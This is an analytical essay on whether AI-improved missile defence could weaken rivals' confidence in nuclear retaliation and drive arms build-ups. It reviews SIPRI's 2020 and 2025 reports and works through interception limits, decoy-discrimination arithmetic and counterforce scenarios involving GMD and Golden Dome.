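# AI-Enhanced Missile Defence and the Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability

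## The SIPRI argument and the ideas behind it

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Missile defence is the attempt to destroy an attacker's missiles or warheads before they reach their targets. The two can conflict because defences that protect a country from attack may also protect it from retaliation, and a government with less to fear from retaliation has less reason to refrain from attacking. Strategists have argued since the Cold War over whether good defences would make nuclear war more or less likely.

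Artificial intelligence (AI) has become part of this old dispute because missile defence depends on sorting large amounts of sensor data within minutes. Machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules, is good at that kind of sorting. In June 2020 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which studies armaments and arms control, published a report on how AI might affect relations between nuclear-armed states. One of its arguments is that if AI improves missile defences, rivals may stop believing that they could retaliate, and may build more or different nuclear weapons in response.

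### Second strikes, vulnerability and stability

Suppose two hostile countries each keep all their nuclear missiles in places the other knows. Whichever fired first might destroy the other's missiles on the ground and avoid retaliation. In a crisis, both governments would have reason to fire quickly, since either could lose its whole arsenal by waiting.

A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, removes that reason. The United States and the Soviet Union secured theirs by spreading warheads across bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (ed. Boulanin, 2019), Jean-Marc Rickli argues that deterrence became stable only once missiles were placed on submarines, because nobody can plan a strike on a submarine whose position only its commander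 knows.

Two rivals that both have a second-strike capability are mutually vulnerable, meaning that each can do unacceptable damage to the other no matter who strikes first. A government can try to escape this vulnerability in two ways. It can prepare a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy an adversary's nuclear weapons before the adversary can use them. Or it can build defences to stop any weapons the adversary still manages to launch.

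Strategic stability has many definitions, the broadest of which mean little more than peaceful relations between states. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman et al., 2020) defines it narrowly as the combination of crisis stability, the absence of incentives to launch a nuclear first strike, and arms-race stability, the absence of incentives to build up nuclear forces. It adds a precondition, borrowed from the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, that countries must be confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent, whether with nuclear weapons or by other means. A country with a sound arsenal therefore fails to meet the precondition if its leaders stop trusting that arsenal, even for bad reasons.

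Such a loss of trust often arises through the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1951. A step that one state takes to feel safer makes its rival feel less safe, and the rival's response then alarms the first state. For example, a government may build missile defences only to protect itself, but its rival sees that it could also attack from behind them. Boulanin and colleagues think that AI makes the dilemma harder to manage than most new weapons do. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI is software with many uses, and outsiders have no good way to verify what it can do. A state therefore has no fixed quantity to measure when it tries to work out how far a rival's AI threatens its deterrent.

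### How SIPRI reached its argument

The 2020 report, by Vincent Boulanin, Lora Saalman, Petr Topychkanov, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson, concluded a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. It surveys public sources on how the eight declared nuclear-armed states use AI or plan to use it, leaving out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. It also draws on workshops held in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka between May 2018 and February 2019, and on a further one in New York that mixed participants from the different regions. At the workshops, AI experts, arms-control practitioners and scholars of nuclear strategy worked through scenarios. Many of them also wrote up their views in three companion volumes, on the Euro-Atlantic region, East Asia and South Asia.

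Meetings like the one in Beijing, which included Chinese, Russian and American experts, are a good way to find out what strategists in rival countries worry about. But experts cannot determine through discussion whether a defence would work or how many warheads its interceptors would miss.

### What the authors write about missile defence

Boulanin and colleagues pick out four uses of AI that could destabilise deterrence:

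- Remote sensing, particularly by large numbers of cheap unmanned vessels, might find and follow missile submarines.
- Better guidance, stealthy drones and cyberattack tools might let a state hit nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons.
- AI might improve missile defence, which they group with anti-access/area-denial, the military term for keeping an opponent's forces out of a region.
- States might put nuclear weapons on aircraft or underwater vehicles that steer themselves.

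Early in the report, Boulanin and colleagues make the technical claim behind the missile-defence item, that machine learning could significantly improve how defensive systems detect, select, track, target and intercept. They start from automatic target recognition, which air defences have used since the 1970s and which compares an incoming object with a stored library of target signatures. Progress has been slow because engineers have to fill the library with samples of each target in every kind of weather and against every background. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, would let the software learn the differences for itself. Generative adversarial networks, which pit two neural networks against each other to produce realistic synthetic data, would supply examples that nobody has recorded. This reasoning is sensible for the report's example of telling a strategic bomber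 from a commercial aeroplane, but recognising a warhead coasting through space among decoys is much harder.

The later paragraph on missile defence and stability is mostly about conventional war rather than retaliation. Boulanin and colleagues argue that as one state's defences improve, its adversary may become less confident that it could carry out a conventional operation against that state. The worried adversary might then turn to low-yield nuclear weapons and mount them on platforms that are more likely to survive but harder to control, such as autonomous combat aircraft or hypersonic glide vehicles (craft that manoeuvre towards their target at more than five times the speed of sound). Their main example of a worried state is the United States, which announced in early 2020 that it had deployed low-yield warheads on submarine-launched missiles. It did so in response to an alleged Russian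 plan to use nuclear weapons early to end a war, and possibly also to Chinese advances in area denial.

Only one sentence in the paragraph, near its end, deals with retaliation, and it does not mention AI. It reports the common view that China and Russia want to preserve their second-strike capabilities with glide vehicles and unmanned underwater vehicles, in response to American missile defence and Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American programme for hitting distant targets quickly without nuclear weapons.

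The SIPRI paper comes closest to connecting all these ideas in a remark about Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered underwater drone. It says that Russian insecurity about American conventional weapons and missile defence, owing notably to American advances in AI, could "arguably" be among the reasons for Russia's interest in the drone. It cites a chapter by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in the volume edited by Boulanin, but Horowitz attributes that interest to fear of America's conventional advantage and nuclear arsenal, and does not mention missile defence.

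### The argument in three links

So anyone who wants the claim about lost confidence in *retaliation* has to assemble it from several places in the report. In the executive summary Boulanin and colleagues write that a state may come to think that a rival's investment in AI, even outside the nuclear field, will one day threaten its second-strike capability, and that this thought could be enough to produce destabilising measures. In the passage on the security dilemma they write that states faced with a rival's AI could lose confidence in their ability to retaliate. Under possible reactions they include a stronger commitment to building nuclear weapons. And in the introduction they point to the way states already react to missile defence programmes as a similar mechanism at work. Put in order, the pieces make a chain:

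1. Better defence: AI improves the tracking and interception of missiles, or a rival comes to believe that it will.
2. Lost confidence: the rival doubts that enough of its weapons would get through if it had to retaliate after a first strike.
3. Build-up: the rival adds nuclear weapons, or builds different ones, to make its threat credible again.

The SIPRI argument draws on Rickli's description of nuclear strategy as "highly psychological". Under link 1, a state might act merely because it believes that another state's AI could defeat its retaliation now or in the near future. Showing that AI cannot make missile defence effective would therefore not be enough to refute the argument. The planners of the state that feels threatened would also have to accept that finding, and to go on accepting it for the decades that a new missile or submarine stays in service. This reliance on belief also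 makes the argument hard to test, since almost any weapons programme is consistent with some fear.

Contributors to the companion volumes link defence and retaliation more directly. In the East Asian collection edited by Saalman (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Nishida describes AI-enabled missile defence as essentially defensive, but warns that when it is coupled with offensive nuclear weapons, an adversary may see it as a threat to the survival of its own forces. Nishida sees no effective solution in the foreseeable future beyond confidence-building steps such as mutual visits.

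Writing on Russia in the Euro-Atlantic volume, Topychkanov notes that the Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads in 1985, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were operationally deployed. He argues that only part of that arsenal would survive an American attack, too little for mass retaliation, and that growing American missile defences might limit the response further.

Saalman reports that a Chinese expert at the Beijing workshop worried that AI-enabled advances in American forces would turn China's second strike into a "third strike". The expert feared that China would suffer successive attacks without getting a chance to retaliate, and so would have to take countermeasures in advance. These remarks come from informed people and describe what their governments fear or might do, but none shows that a government is building a particular weapon because of AI in a rival's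 missile defence.

### Five ways an insecure state might react

A bigger arsenal is only one possible response. Boulanin and colleagues list five, and expect the choice among them to depend on a state's technology, money and politics:

- It could join a capability race in AI, and in its hurry adopt systems that it has not made safe.
- It could modernise or enlarge its nuclear arsenal. Their example is Russian discussion of using nuclear weapons to make up for conventional inferiority, after the United States announced in 2014 a strategy of keeping its military lead through new technology.
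- It could change its nuclear doctrine. China or India might drop their pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.
- It could raise the alert status of its nuclear weapons, so that it could launch them sooner.
- It could automate its launch policy, following the example of Perimetr, a Soviet system designed to start retaliation if an attack had silenced the leadership.

Enlarging the arsenal affects arms-race stability, while looser doctrine, higher alert levels and automated launch affect crisis stability. Even a state that cannot afford a new class of submarine can adopt any of these last three measures. Boulanin and colleagues think some reactions are much more likely than others, and they find it unlikely that any major nuclear power would seriously consider full automation. Workshop participants doubted that insecurity about AI alone would make a state raise its alert level.

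### Caveats, and a complication

SIPRI's 2020 report calls its scenarios speculative and expects the latest advances in machine learning to take many years, if not decades, to become actual military capabilities. It also says that it is hard to imagine AI alone triggering the use of nuclear weapons, and that geopolitical tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much.

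The SIPRI paper also cautions that AI's effect on mutual vulnerability may depend on which side adopts it. Adoption by a dominant power may further weaken a rival's deterrent, while adoption by the weaker power may reduce the imbalance and strengthen mutual vulnerability. The paper lists more survivable delivery systems, such as hypersonic weapons and unmanned submarines, among AI's stabilising effects. A few pages later, it describes similar systems, glide vehicles and underwater drones, as Chinese and Russian responses to American missile defence.

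This shows a tension between the two halves of strategic stability, though not quite a contradiction. A new glide vehicle that can evade interceptors counts against arms-race stability because it is a build-up, but it favours crisis stability because a government sure it can retaliate has no need to fire early. Podvig, as quoted in the paper, calls freedom from pressure to launch in a crisis the "most important" benefit of a secure deterrent. By that ranking, some versions of link 3 would be better than doing nothing.

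### What SIPRI changed in 2025

In June 2025 SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer. They keep the idea that AI outside the nuclear forces can unsettle deterrence, and the emphasis on perception. But they define strategic stability more narrowly, as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first. This definition omits arms-race stability, although they cite the 2020 report as their source.

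Their focus has also shifted to software that advises military commanders and to autonomy in conventional weapons that could be used in a counterforce strike. They mention missile defence only in passing, chiefly in a list that also includes long-range precision weapons, counterspace weapons and cyber capabilities. They think AI-enhanced autonomy is likely to worsen the destabilising effects of these technologies, and that this may drive states to modernise, expand and diversify their nuclear forces, which is close to link 3.

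The 2020 forecast of years or decades already looks too slow in one respect. SIPRI's 2025 paper cites several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar. These were attacks, so they are little evidence of whether AI can stop a ballistic missile.

Chernavskikh and Palayer are more specific than the 2020 report about which nuclear forces may be at risk. Destroying hardened and dispersed forces takes many weapons even with AI, so they expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term. Smaller forces, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable. They also judge that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to doubts about whether its deterrent could withstand advanced American conventional capabilities, which they expect to become more autonomous. They do not mention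 missile defence when discussing the build-up.

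## What AI can add to interception, and what limits it

Link 1 of the SIPRI argument holds only if AI improves missile defence, or at least if a rival believes it will. AI might well help when an interception would fail because the defence handles its data slowly or badly, but not when no interceptor is close enough or the defence has run out of them.

The best-documented example is Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system the United States has deployed to defend its mainland against intercontinental missiles. It consists of satellites, radars and 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each interceptor is a rocket that releases a kill vehicle, a small craft that destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), written by a panel of physicists and engineers, describes the sequence from launch to collision.

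### The steps of an intercept

Heat-sensing satellites and forward radars detect a launch within about a minute. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, written by two industry analysts, suggests that machine learning could help recognise the launch and identify the type of missile. Any seconds saved would matter most to a defence that tries to hit a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines burn. Interceptors based on land, at sea or on aircraft typically have to launch within about 500 kilometres of the collision point and less than a minute after detection.

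AI could speed up the decision to fire, but it could not reduce the distance an interceptor must travel. Interceptors in orbit could be close enough to reach a missile in time, but they keep moving, so a defence needs a great many to have one in range at any moment. The American Physical Society estimates that it would take at least 1,600 to counter a single Hwasong-18, a fast-burning North Korean missile, and about 16,000 to counter ten launched together. These estimates already assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically, so faster decisions would not reduce the numbers much.

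The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Spent rocket stages, debris and any decoys travel with it, and the radars have to follow the whole group. AI could help by merging the readings of many sensors. GMD has only a limited ability to combine the kill vehicle's infrared readings with those from the radars. But software cannot supply readings where there are no sensors. The system's floating X-band radar provides finer detail than its other large radars, but it has to be in position before the attack, and its field of view is too narrow to cover several missiles at once.

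The next step is discrimination, which means telling real warheads from decoys and debris. Without air resistance, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defence has to look for subtler differences, such as how an object tumbles, how warm it is or how it reflects radar. Machine learning is good at finding such faint patterns. But about a minute before impact, the objects appear to the kill vehicle's sensors only as points of light, and the sensors cannot make out more until the last few seconds.

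The defence also has to decide how many interceptors to fire at each object. AI could compare far more ways of allocating them than a human crew could, but it cannot supply more interceptors. The American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five at each object they cannot rule out as a warhead, so a stock of 44 would be enough for about ten objects.

Homing may be the step that AI can improve least. The physicist David Wright says in Scientific American's *What's the Plan for 'Golden Dome'?* that interceptors can now hit their targets "a pretty high percentage of the time" under good circumstances. AI might refine the steering, but a kill vehicle can swerve only as far as its thrusters can push it in the time left, and better steering doesn't help if the vehicle is aimed at a decoy.

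Finally, the defence tries to check whether it has destroyed the target. GMD does this partly with 22 small sensors on commercial satellites, whose single-pixel detectors record the flash of a collision but cannot track anything. A learned classifier might extract more information from the flashes. The American Physical Society thinks that the sensors might distinguish a heavy warhead from a light balloon, but doubts that they could distinguish a warhead from a piece of the rocket. A single pixel may not record enough for any software to make that second distinction.

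### AI in Golden Dome's command and control

In 2026 American officials talked about AI mainly as a way to decide faster. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command and control of Golden Dome, the layered missile defence programme that the United States ordered in January 2025. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) quotes General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, as saying on 14 September that the control system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, and that the military can automate more of it as an attack speeds up. Automation need not involve AI, since fixed rules can also release an interceptor, and his quoted remarks do not specify which decisions a learned system would make.

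The programme's first large tests, one of them in June at White Sands in New Mexico, focused on control software and new links between sensors and weapons. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, described them in August (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). He did not mention AI in those remarks, so the tests provide some evidence of how well the parts connect but little evidence of what AI contributes.

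Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome but think this part of it has had too little attention. In a large attack, they write, there could be hundreds of missiles, each within reach of several orbiting interceptors, and nobody could approve every shot in the seconds available. Officials would therefore have to decide beforehand who may hand control to the machine, and what the machine should do about a track that could be a launch or debris. They reviewed the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rules that would connect sensors to weapons.

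Fast decisions are critical in the boost phase. In the midcourse phase, the defence has 20 minutes or more, and the harder problem is identifying what to shoot at.

### Missed warheads and false alarms

In *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), Weiner and Rocklin worked out how well a defence must discriminate between warheads and decoys. The defence can miss a warhead by taking it for a decoy and ignoring it, or raise a false alarm by taking a decoy for a warhead and wasting interceptors on it.

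In Weiner and Rocklin's model, the sensors score each object by how much it resembles a warhead, and the defence shoots at everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer warheads but firing at more decoys. To reduce both errors at once, the defence has to separate the warhead scores more clearly from the decoy scores. The model measures this separation as *k*, the gap between the average warhead score and the average decoy score, divided by the spread of scores within each group. When *k* is zero, the scores distinguish warheads from decoys no better than chance.

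AI could raise *k* by making better use of the measurements, but only up to a limit. Warheads and decoys usually differ in mass, which no sensor can measure directly, so the defence has to estimate it from evidence such as movement. Objects of the same mass do not all look or move alike. Weiner and Rocklin argue that even a perfect sensor would therefore confuse some warheads with good decoys. Raising this limit would require a new kind of measurement.

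AI could also help to ration the sensors' time, because software handles scheduling problems well, such as deciding where a busy radar should look next. A precise sensor may be able to examine only a few of the objects in an attack. Weiner and Rocklin suggest screening everything with a cruder sensor first and passing the doubtful cases to the precise one. In their example, with one warhead, ten decoys and a precise sensor that can handle three objects, the combination did far better than either sensor alone when interceptors were scarce.

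### What better discrimination is worth

A simple formula gives the number of interceptors that a defence needs:

Interceptors needed = shots per object × (warheads × chance of engaging each + decoys × false-alarm rate)

In a hypothetical attack with 40 warheads and 400 decoys, the defence has a 0.95 probability of engaging each warhead and fires two shots at every object it engages. Each shot has a 0.7 chance of a kill. On average, the defence engages 38 warheads. If it also fires at half the decoys, it needs 2 × (38 + 200) = 476 interceptors. If AI cuts this false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.1, the defence needs 2 × (38 + 40) = 156.

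| Decoys | False-alarm rate | Interceptors needed | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.5 | 476 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 156 | 5.4 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 476 | 5.4 |
| Any number | 0 | 76 | 5.4 |

The last column stays the same because false alarms waste interceptors without letting warheads through. The defence ignores two of the 40 warheads, and both shots fail against 9% of the other 38, so about 5.4 warheads get through. Leakage, the share of incoming warheads that a defence fails to stop, is therefore nearly 14%.

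This holds only if the defence has enough interceptors. With 156 interceptors and the higher false-alarm rate, it could engage only a third of the objects that look like warheads, and if it picked them at random, about 29 of the 40 warheads would get through. AI that cuts false alarms could therefore make a large difference to a defence with a limited stock. But GMD's 44 interceptors would be too few for this attack even if none were fired at decoys.

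The attacker can restore the original burden by bringing five times as many decoys, as the third row shows. But Weiner and Rocklin point out that a missile can lift only so much, so an attacker who wants more decoys has to remove warheads or use smaller ones. Heavy decoys can imitate a warhead closely, but few of them fit on a missile. Light ones fit in large numbers but are easier to recognise, so AI should do best against them.

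Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.1 while still engaging 95% of warheads is also hard. In Weiner and Rocklin's model, it requires raising *k* from about 1.6 to 2.9. If *k* stayed at 1.6, the defence could still reach a rate of 0.1 by raising the threshold, but it would then fail to engage 14 of the 40 warheads.

All these figures assume that shots succeed or fail independently. Two interceptors with the same design flaw will fail together, and so will two that pursue the wrong object on the same bad information. If every failure were shared, the second shot would add nothing, and about 13 warheads would get through instead of 5.4. AI could make this worse if one classifier guided every interceptor, because they would all share any mistake it made.

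Better checking of whether a shot has hit would also save interceptors. If the defence could fire once and fire again only after a miss, it would use 1.3 shots per object on average and need about 101 interceptors instead of 156. According to the American Physical Society, nobody has ever tested GMD this way.

### The evidence from tests and expert studies

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, examined the difficulty of discrimination at the request of Congress. Its report, *MDA Discrimination* (2010), concluded that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can, in principle, field countermeasures (anything added to defeat a defence) that the defence cannot handle at any reasonable marginal cost. The report also noted that much remained to be learned about how practical and effective countermeasures are. It is too old to be much of a guide to modern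 AI, but one of its recommendations, to clear the bottlenecks that kept information from flowing between parts of the system, fits the case for using AI.

Flight tests since then have done little to settle the question. None of the 18 GMD intercept tests up to 2018 used realistic decoys, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019). Many included balloons, but engineers made them look very different from the mock warhead and gave the kill vehicle advance information about what it would detect. Later tests left out decoys that had proved hard to distinguish.

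The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests of GMD since 1999, a rate of 0.55, compared with 0.7 in the worked case. The tests were scripted, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. The society's panel expects GMD to remain unreliable for the next 15 years against anything beyond a few unsophisticated missiles. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive, but says only that GMD has shown it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

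Interceptors in space would avoid decoys only if they hit missiles in the boost phase, before the missiles release them, and that takes thousands of interceptors. Contractors and the Pentagon have therefore proposed using the orbiting interceptors during the midcourse phase as well. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now*, published in February 2026, two MIT researchers object that this would give the interceptors perhaps 15 minutes instead of less than three, but would expose them again to the decoys they were meant to avoid. The satellites would also need replacing about every ten years.

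In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (October 2026), Lamb and Grego write that there is no prospect in the foreseeable future of a defence that could defeat a major Russian or Chinese missile attack. They also doubt that Golden Dome could stop smaller attacks, which the programme's leaders say they will deal with first. A limited strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, according to figures they take from a report that favours homeland defence. The article applies the American Physical Society panel's analysis to Golden Dome. It does not independently confirm that analysis, because Lamb chaired the panel and Grego was a co-chair.

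If they are right, AI-enhanced defences will not take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate with a large force. This is a serious objection to link 1, but its force depends on what the defence has to achieve. The panel asked whether a defence could prevent the death and destruction of a North Korean attack. That requires a nearly perfect defence, since one warhead can destroy a city. A government that relies on retaliation wants to know how many of its warheads would arrive. Lamb and Grego list a ragged retaliation among the smaller attacks that some experts want to defend against. This is the reduced and poorly coordinated strike that a state could launch with whatever survived a counterforce strike. A defence that could stop most of those warheads would fail the panel's test but still alarm the state that relied on them.

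### A comparison of AI and traditional defences

Rahman (2025), in *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence*, reports, based on simulations, that AI-integrated defences significantly outperform traditional ones. In one simulation, 100 missiles attack each system at once, and a random draw decides whether the defence stops each missile. Rahman set the chance of success at 0.8 for the AI system and 0.5 for the traditional one, on the grounds that AI responds faster and adapts better. The AI system stopped 70 missiles and the traditional one 55, but these results only reflect the probabilities Rahman chose, plus random variation.

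Another simulation in the article has similar problems. Its missiles fly at about 2 kilometres per second, while an intercontinental warhead travels at more than 7, and none of its three scenarios includes decoys. Rahman assumes that the AI system will raise more false alarms than the traditional one, then reports that it raised far fewer. The article gives tiny p-values for the differences, but Rahman chose the performance of both systems, so the p-values show only that those choices were different. The article does not show whether AI improves interception.

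### Countermeasures that the software has not seen

A learned classifier depends on its training examples. Analysts at Forecast International doubt that enough suitable data on missile launches exist, and note that any existing data are largely secret. The shortage is probably worse for midcourse discrimination, because rivals do not share their best decoys. The 20 intercept tests in 25 years used decoys that were easy to recognise, so their data would be of little use for training a classifier to recognise harder ones.

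SIPRI researchers hoped that synthetic data would fill such gaps. Forecast International's analysts consider that risky, because models trained this way tend to fail when relevant information is incomplete. Existing simulations are also an unreliable source of data. In 2021 the Pentagon's testing office, as quoted by the American Physical Society, judged that GMD's models lagged behind realistic threats in how they represented countermeasures and debris. More capable AI could help engineers write better simulations, but the engineers would still have to guess what the other side had built.

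Operators might not notice when the software guesses wrong. Suppose in the worked case that an unfamiliar countermeasure cuts the chance of engaging a warhead from 0.95 to 0.5, while the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1. The defence would fire 120 interceptors instead of 156, so it would seem more efficient, even though about 22 warheads would get through instead of 5.4. A cautious operator could have the software treat every unfamiliar object as a possible warhead, but this would bring back the false alarms that AI was supposed to remove.

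A learned classifier might still work, because light objects may share some physical signature that an attacker finds hard to hide. But defenders could trust it only after testing it against countermeasures that its designers had not seen. JASON made a similar proposal in 2010, recommending that an independent agency design countermeasures and fly them against the system.

### Whether the attacker gains as much

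An attacker can also use AI, for example to simulate the defence's sensors and test countermeasures on a computer. Any estimate of how much this would help is an inference, because JASON and the American Physical Society wrote about adaptive opponents in general, not about AI.

The order of moves gives the defender some advantages. In Weiner and Rocklin's model, the defender buys its sensors and interceptors, the attacker then chooses a mix of warheads and decoys, and the defender sets its threshold last, during the attack. The attacker may know how many interceptors there are but does not know the threshold. Software improvements can also come late, because engineers can update a classifier much faster than a rival can redesign a missile. The attacker may also need to flight-test lookalike decoys to be sure they work, and the defender can learn from watching those tests.

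The attacker may not need AI. According to JASON, the technically simplest countermeasure is a salvo, in which so many missiles arrive at once that they overwhelm the defence. It works even against a perfect classifier, because every object in it can be a real warhead. AI probably helps the defender more with sorting objects, but an attacker who can afford more missiles does not need to fool the software. More generally, the American Physical Society argues that the advantage in missile defence at any moment depends on what each side's adaptations cost and how much each is prepared to spend.

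## How better defences weaken confidence in retaliation

The simplest way to beat a missile defence is to fire a large salvo, but a government that has just absorbed a counterforce strike may not have enough missiles left to do so. Link 2 of the SIPRI argument, the loss of confidence in retaliation, depends on this possibility.

### The arithmetic of a ragged retaliation

Three quantities determine how many warheads arrive in retaliation:

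Warheads arriving = arsenal × share surviving the first strike × leakage

The 40 warheads in the worked case could be such a retaliation. Suppose a state owns 400 warheads and 10% of them survive a first strike. It fires the 40 survivors, each with ten decoys, at a defence that has 156 interceptors and the lower false-alarm rate. Leakage is nearly 14%, so about 5.4 warheads arrive.

If the state had fired all 400 warheads before the enemy struck, again with ten decoys each, the same interceptors would have stopped about 35 warheads before running out. They stop about as many in the ragged retaliation, but this is 86% of that attack, compared with 9% of the full one.

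Defence and counterforce also reinforce each other. If a better first strike leaves 20 warheads and their 200 decoys, the defence can fire four interceptors at each suspicious object instead of two, and about 1.2 warheads arrive. Halving the number of surviving warheads therefore cuts the number that arrive by nearly four-fifths, assuming the shots succeed or fail independently.

Without any defence, all 40 survivors would have arrived. The state has several ways to get back to that number:

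| What the state does | Warheads owned | Share surviving | Warheads fired | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 10% | 40 | 5.4 |
| Adds warheads | 750 | 10% | 75 | 40 |
| Protects its warheads better | 400 | 19% | 75 | 40 |
| Adds warheads while the defence grows in step | 2,950 | 10% | 295 | 40 |
| Launches before the attack lands | 400 | 100% | 400 | 365 |

The second and third rows assume that the first 40 surviving warheads exhaust the interceptors, so 35 more survivors mean 35 more arrivals. The state can get those 35 by building about 350 more warheads, nine-tenths of which the first strike would destroy, or by hiding and hardening its existing ones. If the defender keeps buying interceptors, leakage stays at 14% and the arsenal has to grow more than sevenfold.

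Launching early restores the ability to retaliate without new warheads, but it makes crises less stable because leaders have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that threats to China's ability to retaliate could create strong pressure to enlarge its force or adopt a posture such as launch-on-warning.

### Defence as an adjunct to a first strike

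Strategists use the term "damage limitation" for the combination of counterforce and defence. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter, 2016) describes how this would work in a war with China. The United States would attack Chinese nuclear forces on land and at sea, along with the command systems used to launch them, and then try to intercept any missiles China still managed to fire.

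Lieber and Press (2006) made the best-known argument that a weak defence could be useful in this role, before the current interest in AI. In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, they claimed that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy all of an adversary's nuclear forces and so escape retaliation. They agreed with critics of missile defence that Russia or China could overwhelm even a multilayered system in a major attack, but disagreed that such a system was worthless, because its main value would be as "an adjunct to a U.S. first-strike capability". After an American strike, the enemy might have so few warheads and decoys left that even a modest, inefficient defence could deal with them.

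Their evidence was a computer model of a surprise attack on Russia. They aimed at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system, reasoning that Russia's radars would give almost no warning of either. The attack had a good chance of destroying every bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. This remained true when they made American weapons 20% less accurate or only 70% reliable, or made Russian silos 50% harder. But they modelled only the strike, not how many surviving warheads the defence would stop.

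*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), a published exchange with Lieber and Press, challenged their argument on several grounds. Contributor James Wirtz objected that the model's assumptions had determined its result. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. In any crisis serious enough for an American president to consider a first strike, Russia would probably have moved some of them. Lieber and Press had themselves written that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would probably fail. Wirtz also noted that they had not targeted Russia's command posts, which might give the Russians time to launch a disorganised retaliation.

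These objections weaken the claim that a first strike would leave nothing to retaliate with, but they do less to weaken the claim about defence, because a modest defence is best suited to stopping a small and poorly coordinated retaliation.

Lieber and Press credited China with only 18 intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions. China has since built large new silo fields, but silos alone may not help it much. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, models an American strike on them. In the model, no silo survives a strike today, and at most two or three missiles survive one in 2035, even if China keeps the new fields fully loaded. GMD's 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects, so the system might have a chance against three missiles with few warheads and poor decoys, though it would be hopeless against China's full force.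 The model covers only silos, however, and China would also retaliate with mobile launchers and submarines, which an attacker would first have to find.

### What AI could add to the search

AI might help more with this search than with interception. In a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Engineers could train software on parade pictures of Chinese mobile launchers and use it to narrow down where each launcher might be. In most public models, the attacker then bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area requires fewer. To find submarines, AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which might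 detect their wakes on the surface.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that this would be enough. A launcher may drive away before someone can pass its position to a weapon and the weapon can get there. Monitoring submarines would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as in AI.

Missile defence reduces the share of an enemy's arsenal that an attacker has to find and destroy. Without a defence, an attacker willing to risk five or six arriving warheads would have to destroy almost 99% of a 400-warhead arsenal. With the defence in the worked case, it would have to destroy 90%. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives this reduction as one of the main reasons a disarming strike could become feasible.

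An attacker could use missile defence to make up for missing some launchers, but not for missing a fully loaded submarine. Each launcher that escapes adds a few warheads to the retaliation, while a single submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. The defence in the worked example would stop between 35 and 70 of those, depending on how many decoys came with them, and more than 100 would arrive.

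### Why belief can change before capability does

Satellite images can reveal interceptor silos but not improvements in the software that directs the interceptors. In the worked case, better discrimination alone cut the number of arriving warheads from about 29 to 5.4, and a rival counting interceptors would have seen no change.

Winter-Levy argues that rivals might not find out if the United States used AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, whereas if it filled the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence, they would see the construction and have time to respond. But missile defence also depends on software, which rivals can't easily observe, so even those that see the hardware have to guess how good the software is.

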